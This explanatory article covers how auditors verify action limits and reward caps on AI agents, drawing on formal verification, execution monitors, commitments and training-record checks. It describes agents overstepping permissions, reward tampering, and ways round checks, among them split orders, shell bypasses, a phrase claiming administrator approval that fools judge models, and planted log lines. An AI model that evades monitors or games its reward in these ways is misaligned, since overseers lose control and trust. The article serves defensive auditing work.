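# Verifying safety constraints on learning agents from code and training records

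## What does it mean to check a constraint on a learning agent?

A learning agent is a computer program that acts, observes the result, and chooses its next action using a rule it learned in training. Companies now build such agents on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and let them browse the web, write software or spend money. An agent's developer may claim that it can take only certain actions, or that its training stayed within certain limits. To check such a claim without relying on the developer's word, an outside auditor reads the source code, examines the model and goes through the training records.

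Much of the training that matters here is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop. The agent takes an action, and the environment, which is whatever the agent acts on, moves to a new state. The environment then returns that state with a reward, a number for how good the state is. Over many rounds, the agent learns which actions lead to high rewards in which situations. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the policy. In a neural network, the policy is stored in the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, which assigns a probability to each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of the agent's observations,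 actions and rewards so far.

A policy can't act by itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a language model can only produce text that expresses an intent to use a tool, and other software has to carry it out. That software is the harness, and the agent is the model plus the harness. Some engineers use "scaffolding" as a separate term for the prompts and tool descriptions. For an audit, it works better to count these as part of the harness, because a tool description and a spending check are both ordinary code outside the weights.

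In an invented example, a developer trains a purchasing agent for offices. The harness offers four tools: search a catalogue, draft an order, submit an order of up to 500 euros, and ask a human. In training, the agent gets tasks like "buy ten boxes of printer paper that arrive by Friday", and code gives each finished task a reward of at most 1. One attempt, from the first search to the final score, is a rollout. After each batch of rollouts, the training software shifts the weights slightly so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. Each such shift is an update, and the whole run has 2,000 updates. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the full training state from which the run could resume. Later the developer might fine-tune the finished model, that is, train it a little further on new tasks.

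The developer of this agent claims that it cannot submit an order above 500 euros and that no task in training gave a reward above 1.

### Where a constraint can sit

The 500-euro limit is in the harness. *EnvRL* (2026) describes how, in many training environments, the agent picks from a list of valid actions that the environment supplies. The developer can limit the agent by shortening that list. If the set of actions is small and fixed, an action mask can also set the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent chooses. This is harder with language models because their actions are mostly free text. The purchasing agent's model can still write an order for 5,000 euros, and the limit applies only when the harness parses that text and rejects it. The limit therefore prevents the purchase but not the attempt. The auditor has to read the submission tool's source code, in both the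 training and deployed versions, and check the permissions of the account it uses.

The cap of 1 is in the reward function. A reward limit can restrict the size of the reward or what the reward may depend on, such as a rule that the score must not depend on the model's private reasoning. Both kinds change what training encourages without forbidding any action. Checking them requires reading the reward code, the settings file that contains the cap, and, if another language model does the scoring, that model's instructions and the code that decides which parts of a rollout it receives.

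A third option is the training objective, the quantity that the updates push up. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) writes the usual one as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,Y(\tau)\,]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a task drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $\tau$ for a rollout, and $Y(\tau)$ is 1 if the rollout solved the task and 0 if it didn't. A developer who wants the agent to consult people could subtract a penalty $\lambda C(\tau)$ from the reward inside the brackets, with $C(\tau)$ counting the orders that went out without human approval. The auditor then needs the code that computes the update, and also the value of $\lambda$. If the settings file has $\lambda = 0$, the constraint is in the code and has no effect. Even with a sensible $\lambda$, the penalty acts on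 an average over training tasks, and single rollouts can still go wrong.

Finally, the constraint may exist only as learned behaviour. For example, a developer might say that the agent asks a human before any unusual purchase, when no line of code requires this and the agent picked up the habit in training. The relevant file is then the final checkpoint, but nobody can read a rule from its billions of numbers as they could from a program. The auditor has to run the model on test tasks or study its internal computations with interpretability methods, which are still immature. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) distinguishes an AI system's "affordances", its opportunities to influence the world, from its propensities, and lists among the limits of auditing that behavioural tests provide no guarantees.

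Developers' statements often don't make clear where in the system a constraint is located. "Our agent can't spend more than 500 euros" is a claim about the harness, while "Our agent doesn't spend more than 500 euros" might be a claim about the weights. Evidence for one claim is close to useless for checking the other.

### From the code to the deployed agent

Finding the constraint in the right file is only a start. An auditor has to establish three things:

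1. The code implements the constraint.
2. That code is what ran.
3. The resulting model is the one in deployment, and it behaves accordingly.

The idea of a chain comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a way for governments to verify rules on very large training runs. Inspectors keep track of the specialised chips, which log occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. The developer must account for each snapshot with a training record, which Shavit calls a transcript, and the inspectors test whether the record is authentic. If it is, they can use it to check whether the run broke a rule. If any step is missing, the later ones prove nothing, and the same is true of the three conditions above.

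Code can appear to contain a constraint that it fails to implement. In the purchasing example, the reward function might cap the task score at 1 and then, forty lines later, add a bonus of up to 0.2 for speed. An auditor who searches for the cap will find it, even though the agent trained on rewards of up to 1.2.

Developers have been mistaken about what actually ran in their own training. OpenAI had a policy against scoring its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down before answering, because a model under such scoring may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts how OpenAI built a system to scan its past training runs and only then discovered that, in some reinforcement learning runs, the grading models had access to the chains of thought. According to Redwood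 Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic trained its Mythos model, and the error went unnoticed long enough to affect Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 too. Both companies had full access to their own code and logs. An outsider who read only the written policy, and perhaps even one who read only the reward code, would have concluded that they complied. To catch such errors, an auditor needs a trustworthy record of the run and a way to test that record, such as replay, which means rerunning part of the run to check whether it reproduces the recorded result.

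The meaning of "what ran" depends on the claim. It means the training software for the reward cap, but for the 500-euro limit it means the harness on the machines that serve customers today, and the training history hardly matters.

A deployed model may not be the one advertised. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied providers that substitute a smaller model, a compressed copy or a fine-tuned variant. A provider can also mix the genuine model with the substitute, or send only likely test questions to the genuine one. Classifiers that saw only the text output distinguished original models from compressed copies with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. *KBF* (2026) introduced a test that identifies a model by the obscure facts it reliably recalls, and found 7 of 28 real reseller services statistically inconsistent with the model they claimed to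 offer. Resellers have an obvious motive to save money, so this figure is weak evidence of how often developers swap their own models, but it does show that a customer can pay for a model with a known history and receive a different one.

Even with the right weights, a test of the purchasing agent in its training harness may not carry over to the harness that customers use. Hugging Face points out that the same model can act very differently depending on its prompts, tools and memory. The auditor also has to check what the agent did, not just what it wrote. Anthropic's engineering guidance on evaluations gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with a message that the flight is booked, when what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. To test the 500-euro limit, an auditor should count orders in the suppliers' systems.

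Thorough checking of one stage of training doesn't make up for a gap at another. An auditor could verify all 2,000 updates of the purchasing agent's training and find the cap in force every time. If the developer fine-tuned the agent the following week with no cap, the audit wouldn't show that the agent on sale stays within it.

### Commitments

Much of this depends on the files staying unchanged, but the developer could edit the settings file before the audit. The standard remedy is a commitment, in which the developer runs the file through a cryptographic hash function and publishes the resulting short digest. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. When the developer later hands over the file, the auditor recomputes the digest and compares it with the published one.

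*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) calls for a commitment that is binding, so that the developer can't change the content afterwards, and hiding, so that the digest doesn't reveal the content. It suggests that, in practice, a developer can publish hashes of the data and the weights. Short files need extra care because their contents can be guessed. If the reward cap could plausibly be 1, 2 or 10, a competitor can hash all three versions of the settings file and see which digest matches, so the developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

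A training run produces many files, and the developer won't want to reveal them all. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying training that someone else carries out, uses Merkle commitments, which combine digests in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single digest remains. For the purchasing agent, one published digest could commit the developer to the records of all 2,000 updates, and the developer could later reveal any one record and prove it was included by supplying about eleven further digests. *OVIG* randomly selects which stretches of training to audit only after the training has ended and the provider has posted its commitments, because a developer who knew the selection earlier could cheat in all the others.

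None of this guarantees that a file's contents are accurate. A developer can invent a training log and then publish its digest, which commits the developer to that log but doesn't show that the training happened as recorded.

### Who might cheat, and how hard

How much checking is enough depends on what the auditor assumes about the developer. Cryptographers traditionally worked with two kinds of opponent: one who follows the protocol but tries to learn private information from the messages it sees, and one who may break the protocol in any way. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2007) argued that assuming the first kind is too trusting for business and politics, and that protocols secure against the second are too inefficient. They proposed the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Their protocols guarantee that any attempt to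 cheat is detected with probability at least $\varepsilon$, called the deterrence factor. The basic protocol achieves 1/2, and a less efficient version achieves 9/10. The guarantee doesn't prevent cheating, and a cheater who isn't caught keeps the gains.

Work on training records adopted this assumption. Shavit assumes that a developer breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) similarly assumes that a developer lies about its data only if it expects to go undetected.

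Suppose the purchasing agent's developer secretly lifted the reward cap during 200 of the 2,000 updates, and the auditor examines 20 updates at random with a test that always recognises a bad one. The chance of finding at least one is about 88%. If the developer lifted the cap for only 2 updates, the chance falls to 2%. Suppose also that an undetected cheat gains $G$, while a detected one gains nothing and incurs a penalty $P$. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile on average when $(1-\varepsilon)G > \varepsilon P$. Deterrence therefore requires a penalty of about a seventh of the gain when the chance of detection is 88%, but 49 times the gain when it is 2%. This calculation presupposes a developer that maximises its expected payoff, which *OVIG* explicitly assumes. Choi and colleagues accept that a practical check will almost certainly miss a lie about a few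 data points, so they concentrate on lies about a substantial share of the data.

The covert adversary is a reasonable model of a company with a reputation to lose. It is a less suitable model for a government developer that expects no consequences, or for a company that would rather refuse the audit. However, Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

It also leaves out honest mistakes. Nobody chose to expose those chains of thought, so no penalty would have deterred the exposure. Random checks might still have caught it. If the exposed 8% of rollouts had been spread evenly through the run, a random sample of fifty would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one. This check works only if the training record includes what the grader received as well as the score it returned.

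## What can an auditor learn about action limits from the code?

The developer claims that the purchasing agent cannot submit an order above 500 euros. Developers can build such a limit in several ways, and an auditor can conclude much more from some than from others.

The simplest is to leave the tool out. Suppose the harness offers only a catalogue search, order drafts and a way to ask a human. Whatever the model then writes, no function exists that could submit an order. To check this, the auditor finds the place in the harness that matches tool names to functions and reads the list. If the agent needs the tool, the developer can keep it and add a check that refuses some calls:

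```python
def submit_order(order):
    if order.total > 500:
        return "Refused: over the limit"
    return supplier.send(order)
```

The developer could also leave the harness open and subtract a penalty from the training reward for every order above 500 euros.

The missing tool and the refusal check limit the agent's actions whatever its weights are. In the code above, the comparison runs before the order goes out, however well or badly the model was trained. A penalty only discourages the order during training, so the agent might still place it. An action mask works like the refusal check while it is running, but a mask used only in training does not block any actions in deployment.

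Some developers write the rule only in the prompt. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a tool for turning written policies into refusal checks, describes a typical failure of this approach, in which the agent finishes the visible task while silently breaking the policy, and the tool it calls executes the call without raising an error.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) took the written policies of simulated retail, airline and telecom help desks and turned the part that a tool check can enforce into 45 formal rules. Five small and mid-sized Qwen models then attempted 278 tasks each. Without the check, at least 33 forbidden calls went through and changed something, while none did with it. Task success was 72.7% without the check and 70.9% with it when the agents also received an explanation of each refusal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forbidden calls came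 from only 28 of the roughly 1,400 unguarded attempts, so a tester who ran thirty tasks would have had a slightly better than even chance of seeing none, but an auditor can read the refusal rule in the code.

### How to prove that a harness keeps a limit

Four lines of code are easy to read, but in a real harness a call may reach the supplier through a retry, a plug-in or a second agent that took over half the work, and a reader can overlook one of these routes. In formal verification, someone states the limit mathematically, and a program checks a proof that covers every route in the modelled code.

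In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for building agents. As far as they know, nobody had formally verified an agent framework before. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and had language models draft most of the specifications and proofs.

The work begins with a specification, which consists of a small idealised version of the harness and a safety policy. The policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ on each step, where $s$ is the state before the step, $a$ is the model's chosen action, $e$ is the event at the boundary (the effect that leaves the harness), and $s'$ is the state afterwards. For the purchasing agent, the condition could be that if $e$ is an order, its total is at most 500 euros. A refused action produces an event with no effect, so it satisfies the condition.

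The next step is a model of the boundary, which lists every kind of action the AI can emit and details how the harness turns actions into events. The model represents the AI as a procedure with no body, so Dafny must allow for it returning any action of the permitted types at any moment. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The proof therefore needs no assumptions about the AI's goals or capabilities.

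The last part is a refinement proof, which connects the detailed model to the idealised one. It has to establish three facts:

1. The two start in matching states.
2. Whenever the detailed model takes a step, the idealised one can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, and the two end in matching states again.
3. If the idealised step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed step.

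In a separate proof, Moon and Varshney show that the idealised version satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions. It follows by induction that every step of every run of the detailed model also satisfies the policy. Dafny can also compile the verified code into executable Python.

The Dafny proof for PocketFlow shows that the agent reads files only under a configured workspace folder, calls only tools on an allowlist, and never exceeds a maximum number of steps. Checking the proof took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the agent's workflow, so an auditor with the Dafny files could easily repeat it. The auditor would still have to read the specification closely, because none of the three properties limits the size of an order. If `submit_order` is on the allowlist, an order for 5,000 euros satisfies all of them. The method could cover the 500-euro limit, because a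 policy may refer to an action's arguments, but somebody would have to write that policy and prove that the agent follows it.

The guarantee also depends on several things that Dafny doesn't prove. The most important is what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which requires every effect the agent can have on the outside world to pass through the modelled boundary. If other code in the same process can contact the supplier directly, the limit fails even though the theorem is still true. Moon and Varshney also assume that Dafny and the small piece of code that converts the model's raw text into typed actions are correct. The theorem is about the detailed model, so it leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware faults in the running program. It covers the compiled version, which isn't the same code as the ordinary PocketFlow package.

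A proof can be correct and still establish nothing useful. A language model that sees the code while drafting a specification may just describe what the code does, so Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that wrote the safety property. They also required every proof to fail when they deliberately damaged it. In one comparison, they let the drafting model see the code of an agent that retrieves documents from an approved list. Their template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. The drafting model left the tool-call field empty, so "every recorded tool call is on the allowlist" was true only because no tool calls were recorded. The specification still passed all their tests. An auditor can catch this failure by asking for a run in which the property has something to apply to.

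*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, raises a broader version of this concern. Automatic translation of written rules into formal ones usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong, and a proof based on a mistranslated rule gives false assurance.

### Which limits a monitor can enforce

A refusal check is a simple case of an execution monitor, a program that watches another program's actions and can stop them. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), characterised exactly which policies such monitors can enforce. As Basin (2012) summarises the result, they are limited to safety properties, which a system can violate only by doing something bad at some definite point. Write a policy as a set $P$ of endless action sequences. It is a safety property if, for every sequence $x$ outside $P$,

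$$\exists n\ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P,$$

meaning that after some finite number $n$ of actions, no continuation $y$ can make the sequence compliant again.

"No order above 500 euros" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite point, when the agent places the offending order. "A valid invoice must eventually be paid", an example from *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), is not a safety property. The agent could always pay tomorrow, so no finite log proves a violation. A thirty-day deadline solves this for an auditor, who can see on day 31 that nobody paid. It doesn't fully solve it for a monitor. Basin refines Schneider's result by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and a monitor can't prevent time from passing.

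Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a version of the result for agents that use tools. Ray calls a gate (a monitor that decides before each action takes effect) sound if it never lets a violation through, and transparent if it never interferes with a compliant sequence. Transparency matters because a gate that blocks everything would also be sound. A gate with both properties exists exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which sequences are still compliant. When these conditions hold, the gate can keep track of the sequence so far and refuse any action that would break the policy. The invoice example shows why the policy must be a safety property. On each day without payment the agent could still comply, so a transparent gate has to let it carry on with other things. The gate therefore allows the endless sequence in which the invoice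 is never paid, and is not sound.

All of this assumes that the gate can classify actions correctly. Ray's running example includes a rule that an assistant must never email personal information to a recipient outside an approved list. The gate can look up the recipient mechanically, but deciding whether the text contains personal information takes judgement. In practice another language model has to make that decision, and it will sometimes be wrong. The theorem then guarantees only that the gate acts correctly on the answers it gets.

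Ray also studied a statistical guarantee for such fallible judges. The developer tunes the judge's threshold on known violations so that the expected share of unsafe runs stays below a target. The guarantee holds if future violations are statistically similar to the known ones, but the tuning may achieve it by blocking everything. When Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions with a target of 5%, every judge had to block all the instructions. The test was small and used bare instructions, not real tool calls with their context. Ray also tested a deliberate attack by adding a short phrase to the judges' input, a claim that an administrator had already approved the action. The share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

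In live runs, a gate built on a model with 3 billion parameters reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes (4.7% to 0.4%). It did this by blocking 78% of calls, and the agent's success rate on its real tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 episodes, the gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present, because a refusal changes what the agent tries next. An auditor therefore can't predict how a gate will perform from logs of the agent running without one.

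Some harms never involve a tool call. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks that caused harm through the agent's reply to the customer succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the guard and 41.0% without it.

Many rules require both judgement and a check of past events, and it helps to separate the two tasks. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label individual events, such as "the customer confirmed payment", and formal logic to check their order. With this method, even small labelling models matched or beat frontier models that judged the whole log on their own. The frontier models were less accurate when the relevant events were further apart.

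### Ten orders of 499 euros

Suppose the purchasing agent buys 4,990 euros' worth of equipment that the office needs by submitting ten orders of 499 euros each. Every order passes the check in `submit_order`, and the code has no bug. An auditor would be right to report that the agent can't submit an order above 500 euros, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that it can't spend more than 500 euros in total.

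Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe nearly the same case. Their purchasing agent may spend at most 100 dollars per purchase and 250 dollars per day, and it makes three purchases of 90 dollars. They point out that a more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't help, because each purchase is allowed and only the total of 270 dollars exceeds the daily limit.

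What helps is a limit on the sum. *RATION* (2026) distinguishes a per-action limit, which caps a number in one call, from a total limit, which caps the number of calls or the accumulated value across calls. If $v_i$ is the value of order $i$ and $C$ is the total limit, the harness should refuse order $n$ unless

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \le C,$$

where the sum runs over the orders already accepted and the new one. With a daily limit of 1,000 euros, the first two orders bring the total to 998 euros. The third would bring it to 1,497, so the harness refuses it, and the remaining seven fail in the same way. This is still a safety property. The gate just has to remember one number, which the four-line check doesn't do.

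That number gives the auditor more code to read, and there are several ways to get it wrong. Ray's example of a cumulative cap applies per recipient, so an agent could send one 499-euro order to each of ten suppliers without reaching it. A daily limit resets at midnight, so the agent could spend 998 euros just before then and another 998 just after. If the harness waits for the supplier's confirmation before updating the total, ten orders sent at the same moment may all pass while the total is still zero. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by recording a reservation before the tool runs and keeping it if the outcome is unknown.

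*Concordat* (2026), a software library for coordinating agents, had two faults in the code that enforces agents' budgets. When an agent hands work to another agent, it also passes on part of its budget, and the library subtracts that amount from the first agent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by passing on a negative one. The same version let agents keep running after they had exhausted their dollar budget. The next version fixed both faults. An auditor who had only confirmed that a budget check existed would have missed them.

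Refunds can make a budget harder to verify. Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a set of rules ever forbids anything. An algorithm does exist for totals that only grow and that the rules compare with fixed numbers. This second result doesn't cover a budget that returns money for cancelled orders, which is a small reason to keep counting those orders until the next day.

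### From a permitted call to its effect

Even a correct running total adds up `order.total`, a number in the agent's call, but the company pays whatever the supplier charges, which may also include delivery and tax. If the item is a subscription at 499 euros a month, one permitted call costs 5,988 euros over a year, and neither the per-order limit nor the daily limit blocks it.

Sometimes the number is correct when the harness checks it but changes afterwards. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a manager has to review any customer with past losses above $250,000. The check runs when the file shows $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, but the check doesn't run again, and the customer gets an automatic quote. The purchasing agent has the same weakness if it can still edit the order after the harness checks the draft. The auditor should find the last point at which the amount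 can change and make sure the check comes after it. A spending limit on the company's payment card would be better, because it applies to the actual payment.

An auditor can also apply such rules to past logs if the logs contain the relevant history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on published recordings of agents under attack, with rules such as "no payment without an earlier approval". In one large collection, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs, and 79.2% of the harmless runs in banking. The recordings in that collection contained no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment. To demonstrate compliance, a developer has to log approvals and times as well as actions.

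The history must also come from a source the attacker can't write to. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that a payee must have appeared earlier in the record. One planted line defeated the rule in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only payees from the specific lookup that should supply them stopped this attack without reducing detection.

A permitted call can be wrong for reasons other than its amount. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to find where agents overstep their permissions during realistic work. It has 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task defines which tools, files and records the agent may use, and includes plausible decoys outside that scope. The agents don't see the audit rules. During a run, the framework logs every tool call, resource access and message between agents.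 It then compares these logs with the rules, so it doesn't rely on the agents' own reports.

The overall score is

$$\text{Score} = \text{SAR} \times (0.7\,\text{TCR} + 0.15\,\text{AVS} + 0.15\,\text{PB}).$$

SAR (safety adherence rate) measures how well the agent stayed within its permissions for tools, resources and information. TCR measures task completion, AVS measures the validity of individual actions, and PB measures stability under disturbances such as hidden instructions in a tool's output. Because SAR multiplies everything else, an agent can't make up for violations by finishing the task.

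Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness. Overall scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 in their results table, although their text gives the best score as 0.32. In all ten combinations, adherence was lower for resources (0.14 to 0.71) than for tools (0.36 to 0.85). The agents mostly picked a sensible tool and then used it on the wrong file or record. The purchasing agent would be making the same mistake if it placed a permitted order but charged it to another department's budget. An allowlist of tools doesn't prevent that, so the auditor also has to look for checks on the arguments passed to each tool.

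The choice of harness also affected safety adherence, but in no consistent direction. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 in the OpenClaw harness and 0.34 in OpenAI's own Codex, where it completed more of the tasks and took many more actions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.34 in OpenClaw and 0.43 in Anthropic's Claude Code. All these scores come from recorded behaviour in mostly simulated services. They are good evidence of where agents break safety constraints when they have the opportunity, but they can't establish that a harness would refuse a call that no agent tried.

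### Ways around the check

The most common reason to distrust a correct check is that the agent also has a general-purpose tool, such as a shell, which runs any command the model writes. If the purchasing agent has a shell and can reach the supplier's password, it can place an order without calling `submit_order`. Moon and Varshney accept that a shell in the action list reduces their guarantee to whatever the shell allows. Sankar and colleagues block tools whose effects they can't model, including shells, and calls to such tools made up 13% of the calls they stopped during attacks. A purchasing agent can do without a shell, but a programming agent often needs one, and then the auditor learns more from the permissions of the account that runs the shell than from the list of tools.

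Strict blocking can also make an agent less useful. In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, the agents were allowed to read data but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9% of cases instead of 57.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because many of those tasks required changes. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, success on them stayed the same. When a developer presents a low attack success rate, an auditor should also ask which harmless tasks the agent could still complete.

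Settings can override a limit written in the code. The limit in `submit_order` is written as 500, but most developers would read it from a settings file, and a value on the production server may replace the one in the file. In the PocketFlow proof, the developer likewise supplies the workspace folder, the allowlist and the maximum number of steps as constants, and the theorem holds for any values. If the developer sets the workspace to the root of the disk, the agent may read every file on it and the proof remains valid. The auditor therefore needs the settings that the live system loaded, ideally with a commitment to them. The auditor should also search the code for test modes that skip the check.

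Harnesses also rely on third-party packages. If the purchasing agent's budget check came from *Concordat*, the auditor could read every line of the developer's own code and still miss the fault with negative amounts. The limit would work or fail depending on whether the server had version 0.0.3 or 0.0.4. The auditor should therefore ask for the exact version and digest of each package, not just its name, and compare them with what is installed.

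Finally, an auditor shouldn't accept a sandbox's code as proof that the agent is isolated. Incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 showed that a sandbox can be less closed than its code specifies.

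## What can an auditor learn about reward limits, and what do they guarantee?

The purchasing agent's developer also claims that no task in training gave a reward above 1, which is a limit on size. A limit on dependence would be a promise that the reward never depended on the model's private reasoning. An auditor checks both promises in the reward function. Suppose it looks like this:

```python
def reward(task, rollout):
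    visible = remove_reasoning(rollout)
    score = judge(task.instructions, visible)
    score = score + speed_bonus(rollout)
    return max(-1.0, min(score, 1.0))
```

The size limit is easy to confirm. The last line keeps the result between -1 and 1 whatever number the judge returns, and because it comes last, it also covers the speed bonus. The auditor then has to check that the training loop uses this value and adds nothing to it later.

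The promise about reasoning takes longer to check because the auditor has to trace every input. The judge gets the rollout without the reasoning, but `speed_bonus` gets the whole rollout. If it counts all the words the model wrote, a long chain of thought lowers the reward, so the reward depends on the reasoning even though no grader read it.

Write the reward as $R(c, z)$, where $c$ is the chain of thought and $z$ is everything else in the rollout. The promise is that

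$$R(c, z) = R(c', z) \quad \text{for all } c, c', z.$$

An auditor with a complete and honest list of rewards can check the cap, since a single reward of 1.2 disproves it. The auditor learns almost nothing about what the rewards depended on, because showing that they depend on $c$ requires two rollouts that differ only in $c$.

### What a cap on the reward bounds

Reinforcement learning usually aims at the return, the sum of the rewards in a rollout. Many algorithms multiply each later reward by another factor of $\gamma$, the discount, so that distant rewards count for less. If every reward $r_t$ lies between -1 and 1, then

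$$|G| = \left|\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Without discounting, the bound is the number of steps, so a rollout of 1,000 steps can return up to 1,000. If the rollout has no maximum length either, there is no bound.

How much total reward "no reward above 1" allows therefore depends on how often the reward function runs. If the purchasing agent's function runs once per task, a task can yield at most 1, but if it runs after every action, a task with forty actions can yield 40. The auditor has to find out how often the training loop calls the function, and read the discount and the maximum number of steps from the settings.

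The same line of code also caps penalties. Suppose the developer subtracts 5 for every order sent without human approval. The last line turns any score below -1 into -1, so most of the penalty disappears. If rewards come after every action, the agent can make up for the violation with one good step. An auditor who finds a large penalty in the code should check whether clipping reduces it.

### Rescaling and clipping

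Even a correct cap may have no effect on training, because many training methods for language models don't use the raw reward. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the update depends on how each attempt compares with the rest of its group. The usual formula for this comparison, the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

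where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable. Here are four groups of four attempts, with the population standard deviation:

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | -1, -1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | -1, -1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 10 | -0.65, -0.65, -0.42, 1.72 |
| 0, 0, 1, 10, clipped at 1 | -1, -1, 1, 1 |

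The rewards in the second group are ten times as large as in the first, but the model gets exactly the same update. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies both the numerator and $\sigma$ by that constant, so it cancels. A developer could therefore divide every reward by ten to keep it below 1 and truthfully report the cap, but the model's updates would be the same as before.

Clipping does change the update. Without clipping, the attempt in the third group that earned 1 has a negative advantage because another attempt earned 10, so training makes it less likely. With clipping, training encourages both equally. The auditor therefore has to check whether the code divides or clips rewards, and whether it does so before or after normalisation.

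With normalisation, no advantage in a group of $n$ attempts can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 1.73 for four attempts and 2.65 for eight, however large the rewards are. This bound, rather than the reward cap, keeps a single attempt from dominating the update.

A small reward can have a large effect on the update. Suppose all four attempts solve the task, and two of them also get a speed bonus of 0.2, added after the reward is capped. The rewards are 1, 1, 1.2 and 1.2, and the advantages are again -1, -1, 1 and 1. On a task that the agent already solves every time, the bonus therefore determines the whole update. If the clipping comes after the bonus, as in the code above, all four rewards are 1 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

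Some implementations subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Rescaling the rewards then changes the size of the update, much as changing the learning rate would. Whether to divide is often a single setting, and an auditor can't interpret the cap without knowing it.

### Why a capped reward doesn't bound behaviour

An agent with a capped reward may not stop once it has done enough, because it can always make the maximum reward a little more likely. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 1 if the printer paper arrives by Friday and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is the probability that the paper arrives on time. If each supplier independently delivers on time in 98% of cases, ordering from a second supplier raises that probability to 99.96%, and ordering from a third raises it to 99.9992%. Changing the delivery record that the reward code reads might be an even more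 reliable way to get the reward.

Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of a machine that has to produce a fixed number of paperclips and is never completely certain that it counted correctly. One response is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough. For example, the agent could take any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. However, an extreme plan can also pass that test, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer a modest one.

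Jessica Taylor's proposal of 2015, quantilization, does give one. It starts with a base distribution $P$ over actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as what a human buyer would do. The agent ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ as measured by $P$, and picks one of these at random in proportion to $P$. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a closed-form definition that also handles ties. It follows from this definition that the agent chooses any action $x$ with a probability of at most $P(x)/q$, and so for any cost $C(x) \ge 0$,

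$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[C].$$

If the human buyer does something disastrous once in 100,000 orders and $q$ is 0.1, the agent does so at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the reward is badly wrong, whereas no cap can guarantee such a bound.

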